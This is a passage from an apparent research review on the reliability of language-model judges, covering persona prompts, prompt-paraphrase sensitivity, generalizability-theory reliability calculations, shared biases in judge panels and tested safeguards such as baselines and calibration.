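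Messages written for the wrong profile still beat the original verdict by 0.32 to 0.53 standard deviations, so most of the benefit may have come from having Qwen rewrite the verdict at all. Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge that LLM judges tend to prefer AI-generated text, but argue that this can't affect their results because all the personalised messages were AI-generated. That argument holds only for comparisons between those messages, because the original verdicts came from Full Fact's articles.

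The paper also reports that the matching message ranked first or tied for first in 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the reader. By this measure, a reader that gave all four messages the same score every time would score 100%.

The differences between personality groups are equally uncertain. Models given profiles with more positive labels, such as "agreeable" and "open", scored the messages higher, and models given neurotic profiles scored them lower. Neurotic people may be harder to persuade, or the models may give lower ratings whenever a prompt describes them in negative terms. The researchers say tests with human participants are the most important next step.

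*Large Language Model Agent Personality and Response Appropriateness* (2025) uses Google's Gemini to judge the personality of replies written by an OpenAI model, so that no model grades its own work. But a separate judge doesn't replace human readers, because two models trained on similar text can share the same stereotype of an introvert.

### Persona effects and ordinary rewording

Any change to a judge's prompt can change its verdicts, even a rewording that keeps the same meaning. A difference in verdicts between a persona prompt and the baseline is evidence of a persona effect only if it is larger than the differences that rewording produces.

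In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts disagreed with its own majority verdict on the same pair. On ten of the questions, Yagubyan also tried a second prompt with the same meaning, running each prompt 20 times. The preferred answer changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question.

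Those 20 cases are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the five reversals may come from random variation between runs. The answers were also deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The test is a good indication of what can happen when two systems are nearly equal, but most comparisons should be more stable.

The largest of these tests, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, October 2026), gave five judge models the original prompt and four paraphrases for a range of grading tasks. When the prompt stayed the same, repeated verdicts had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged 0.40 over the main types of task, and the paper reports 0.24 for the experiments as a whole. Human annotators who worked from the same paraphrases reached 0.80. Paraphrasing also changed personality scores in PERSIST, so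 the problem isn't specific to grading.

The researchers then had one judge model rank four models under each of the five wordings. Three of the four had been judges in the first test. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | Average τ between wordings | Rank positions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue quality, DailyDialog | 1.00 | 0% |
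| Dialogue quality, Topical-Chat | 0.83 | 10% |
| Dialogue quality, persona-based chats | 0.80 | 10% |
| Summary quality, SummEval | 0.64 | 40% |
| Correctness of answers, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 | 43% |

Rankings were least stable for factual answers on SQuAD v2, where GPT-4o ranged from first to third place and a Qwen model from first to last. Yet in the first test, SQuAD v2 was one of only two tasks where the five judges' average agreement between wordings passed the usual threshold for acceptability. This is probably because strong models score close together on easy factual questions, so a few changed verdicts are enough to reorder them. Agreement on individual answers therefore doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, though a ranking can sometimes be stable despite poor agreement.

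To test a persona against this background, a researcher needs several wordings of both the persona prompt and the baseline. Suppose five baseline wordings give accuracies of 83, 84, 85, 86 and 87%, and five wordings of a persona give 81, 82, 83, 84 and 85%. The persona's average is 2 points lower, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.3 to 4.3 points. With only one wording of each, the persona could have appeared between 6 points worse and 2 points better.

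Random variation from rewording the prompt probably doesn't explain the small judges' large losses in accuracy. With one-word verdicts, the lenient persona lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 10.2 points, while the other five all left it within 1.4 points of its baseline. Smaller effects in the same study are harder to interpret. All six personas raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy by 0.8 to 2.2 points, but any additional system prompt might have done the same.

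### Evidence that judges are more stable

Other studies found much less sensitivity to wording. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two GPT-OSS models graded solutions to research-level mathematics problems under three different prompts. The prompts changed the scale of the scores, but the rankings of solutions correlated above 0.9 across prompts. Each score was an average of 64 calls, which removes most of the random variation in a single verdict.

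Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, made a smaller change by removing the list of valid scores from a prompt for grading summaries. About 30% of scores moved by one point. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, 439 of 495 scores either matched the human score under both prompts or missed it under both. This measure somewhat overstates the judge's consistency, because it counts a score that moved from one wrong value to another as unchanged.

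Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested how consistently seven judges graded when their prompts contained typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. Larger models were generally more consistent on text, and more detailed instructions usually helped, but no judge was consistent on every criterion. The larger GPT-4o was much more consistent than GPT-4o-mini when grading the fluency of summaries, but less consistent when grading their coherence. The researchers regard a fully rewritten prompt as a new measuring instrument, so their results don't conflict with those of Subasic and colleagues.

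Judges' scores can also depend on how an answer is worded or formatted. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on answers altered in ways that shouldn't affect the score. The judges usually gave a paraphrased answer the same score, but were less consistent when extra spaces and line breaks were added. Essay scores from 1 to 6 were less stable than yes-or-no verdicts. Most tests used only ten samples, so a single changed verdict shifted the result by ten percentage points.

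Together, these studies suggest that model judges give the most consistent results when the change in wording is small, the task requires a simple verdict, and researchers average the results of many calls. A persona prompt usually changes the wording a lot, and many evaluations call the judge only once.

### How many personas and runs to use

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, shows how much repeated grading improves a result. Kishore applies it to prompts, models and runs. With personas as the only condition that varies, the score that persona $p$ gives system $s$ on run $r$ is

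$$X_{spr} = \mu + a_s + b_p + c_{sp} + e_{spr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_s$ is how far the system is above or below it, and $b_p$ is the persona's general leniency. The term $c_{sp}$ is the persona's particular liking or dislike for that system, and $e_{spr}$ is the variation left over between runs. If every persona grades every system, $b_p$ adds the same amount to all of them and can't affect their order. The reliability of the ranking is then

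$$G = \frac{V_s}{V_s + \dfrac{V_{sp}}{n_p} + \dfrac{V_e}{n_p n_r}},$$

where $V_s$ is the variance between the systems graded, $V_{sp}$ the system-by-persona variance, $V_e$ the residual variance, $n_p$ the number of personas and $n_r$ the number of runs for each persona. $G$ is 1 if all the variation in the averaged scores comes from lasting differences between the systems.

If $V_s = 0.04$, $V_{sp} = 0.02$ and $V_e = 0.04$, then with one persona and one run, $G$ is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02 + 0.04), or 0.40.

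| Personas | Runs per persona | Scores per system | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.88 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.67 |

Five personas with one run each give a much more reliable ranking than one persona with five runs, though the total number of runs is the same. More runs reduce only the residual variance, whereas more personas also reduce the system-by-persona variance. With these figures, the reliability of a single persona's ranking can't exceed 0.67, however many runs it does. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.70 for decisions about groups and 0.80 for individuals. Six personas with one run each would reach 0.80.

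For absolute scores, differences in leniency between personas also matter, so the denominator needs another term, $V_p/n_p$, where $V_p$ is the variance in leniency. If $V_p$ is 0.03, the reliability with five personas and one run falls from 0.77 to 0.69. A panel can therefore be reliable enough to rank systems but not to decide which ones pass a fixed mark.

The variances have to come from a trial in which every persona grades every system at least twice. With only one run, a persona's tendency to mark down a particular system can't be distinguished from random variation. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses a similar formula to decide whether an audit of chatbots' brand recommendations needs more runs or more models.

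Repeating the same prompt can make a judge look more reliable than it is. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), the judge scored 20 responses twice and gave each one the same scores both times, which produced a perfect reliability coefficient. A judge that gave arbitrary but fixed scores would also get a perfect coefficient. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) also relies on repetition, averaging three calls to a judge in the role of a personality psychologist. Averaging reduces random variation but doesn't remove any preference that comes from the role or its wording.

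Kishore's worked example, which uses simulated data, shows how large this error can be. Repeated runs of a single prompt and model agreed almost perfectly, with coefficients of 0.91 to 0.94. When prompts and models were also counted as sources of error, the reliability of one score was 0.74, and five runs raised it only to 0.78. Four runs spread across two prompts and two models gave a reliability of 0.88.

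### Why averaging keeps a shared bias

Averaging works because different personas make different errors, which partly cancel out. It doesn't remove errors that all the personas share. Suppose system A has a true quality of 0.70 and system B 0.72, and every persona scores A 0.05 too high because its answers are longer. As the panel grows, its average approaches 0.75 for A and 0.72 for B, which is the wrong order.

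The reliability formula can't detect a bias that all personas share, because it counts the resulting variance as real differences between systems. In the example with five personas and one run, suppose a shared preference for long answers adds another 0.04 to the variance between systems, unrelated to their true quality. $G$ then rises from 0.77 to 0.87, while the share of variance that reflects true quality falls from 0.77 to 0.43.

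Kishore built a bias of this kind into the simulated scores. The combined scores from four prompts and three models correlated at 0.88 with human scores and passed the usual tests of agreement. However, they rose more with response length than human scores did, by 0.23 points per standard deviation of length. Kishore found the bias by testing whether the difference between model and human scores depended on length, a check that requires human scores.

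Personas played by one model are especially likely to share biases, since they share everything the model learned in training. Even different models make many of the same mistakes. Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible three-member juries from their five best judges and took the majority verdict. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge. If $\epsilon$ is each judge's error rate and $\rho$ the correlation between judges' errors, the variance of the average error across $K$ judges is

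$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\,[1+(K-1)\rho].$$

Averaging the scores of three judges cuts the variance to a third of one judge's if their errors are independent, but only to 93% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9.

### Which safeguards researchers have tested

Studies by Laddha and colleagues and by Mohtadi and Mackenzie used a no-persona baseline to detect changes in judges' scores. The baseline can show that a persona changed the result, but only an answer key or human ratings can show which result is better. Any reported range should also include the baseline. For Qwen3 4B with one-word verdicts, Laddha and colleagues report a range of 1.4 points across the six personas, although the furthest persona was 2.2 points from the baseline.

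Paraphrase controls have some support too. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) compared neutral paraphrases of coding tasks with versions rewritten to suit users such as a beginner or an AI researcher. The personalised versions often changed which model the judge preferred, while the neutral paraphrases mostly did not. The study rewrote the tasks, not the judge's instructions, but the same control would work for a judge. In a related check, Mohtadi and Mackenzie took personas for three of their roles from two collections. The source of the description mattered less than the role, which suggests that those effects didn't depend on one particular set of descriptions.

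The benefit of combining verdicts from several paraphrases is less clear. Subasic and colleagues compared ways of doing this on three datasets with human scores. Keeping a score only if more than half of the five wordings agreed on it gave the highest correlation with the human scores, between 0.55 and 0.63, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 for a plain average. But this rule discards items without a majority, which are probably the hardest. When the researchers kept those items and used their average score, the method beat the plain average on only one dataset. They also acknowledge that some of the gain may come from repeated judging and not from varied wording.

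Yagubyan advises researchers to publish how often verdicts change and to mark close comparisons as uncertain. This prevents readers from mistaking a fragile result for a firm one, though it doesn't make the judge more accurate. A study with personas could report each persona's average score, how much its runs vary and how many systems change rank.

Calibrating model judges against human annotations has produced mixed results. Li and colleagues adjusted each judge's scores to match the annotations and rebuilt their jury of models. The jury's rank correlation with people rose from 0.67 to 0.69 on one task and fell from 0.49 to 0.46 on another. Their method, isotonic calibration, can raise, lower or merge scores but can't reverse the order of two scores from the same judge. It could therefore correct for a persona that makes a judge too strict overall, but not for one that makes it favor the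 wrong system. Each new persona would also need its own calibration, because the judge may use the scale differently.

Mixed panels work better if researchers choose the members well. Li and colleagues used human scores to train a system that picks the most reliable judges for each item from a pool of ten models. On the task of checking whether answers were supported by their sources, the chosen panel's rank correlation with people was 0.68, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a simple average of all ten, so including weak judges lowered agreement with people.

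Researchers haven't settled what a panel should vary. Subasic and colleagues got more reliable results by varying the wording than by varying the model, while in Kishore's simulated data the choice of model mattered more. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), the prompt accounted for little of the variance compared with other sources. Researchers would have to estimate these variances for their own task before deciding.

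There is less evidence for panels of different personas than for panels of different models. Borah and colleagues found that mixed-party groups did better than most one-party groups, but they didn't test groups without a party. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026) proposes basing each persona's ratings on documented evidence about users instead of just a trait label. This might make the personas more realistic, but it wouldn't remove biases that come from using the same model to play them all.

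Activation capping might keep a judge close to its default character, but its published tests concerned harmful answers and general ability, not grading.

Plebe and colleagues recommend separating fact-checking from the persona, but this remains a proposal. In the debunking experiment, Qwen was told to leave the facts unchanged, but one version of the Bourla verdict adds that he had "shown full confidence in the vaccine", which the original does not mention. The simulated readers rated only persuasiveness, so an invented detail could have raised a message's score. A model without a persona could compare each message with Full Fact's article and reject any unsupported addition before the readers see it. Researchers could test this check by counting the errors that human fact-checkers find in the messages with and without it.
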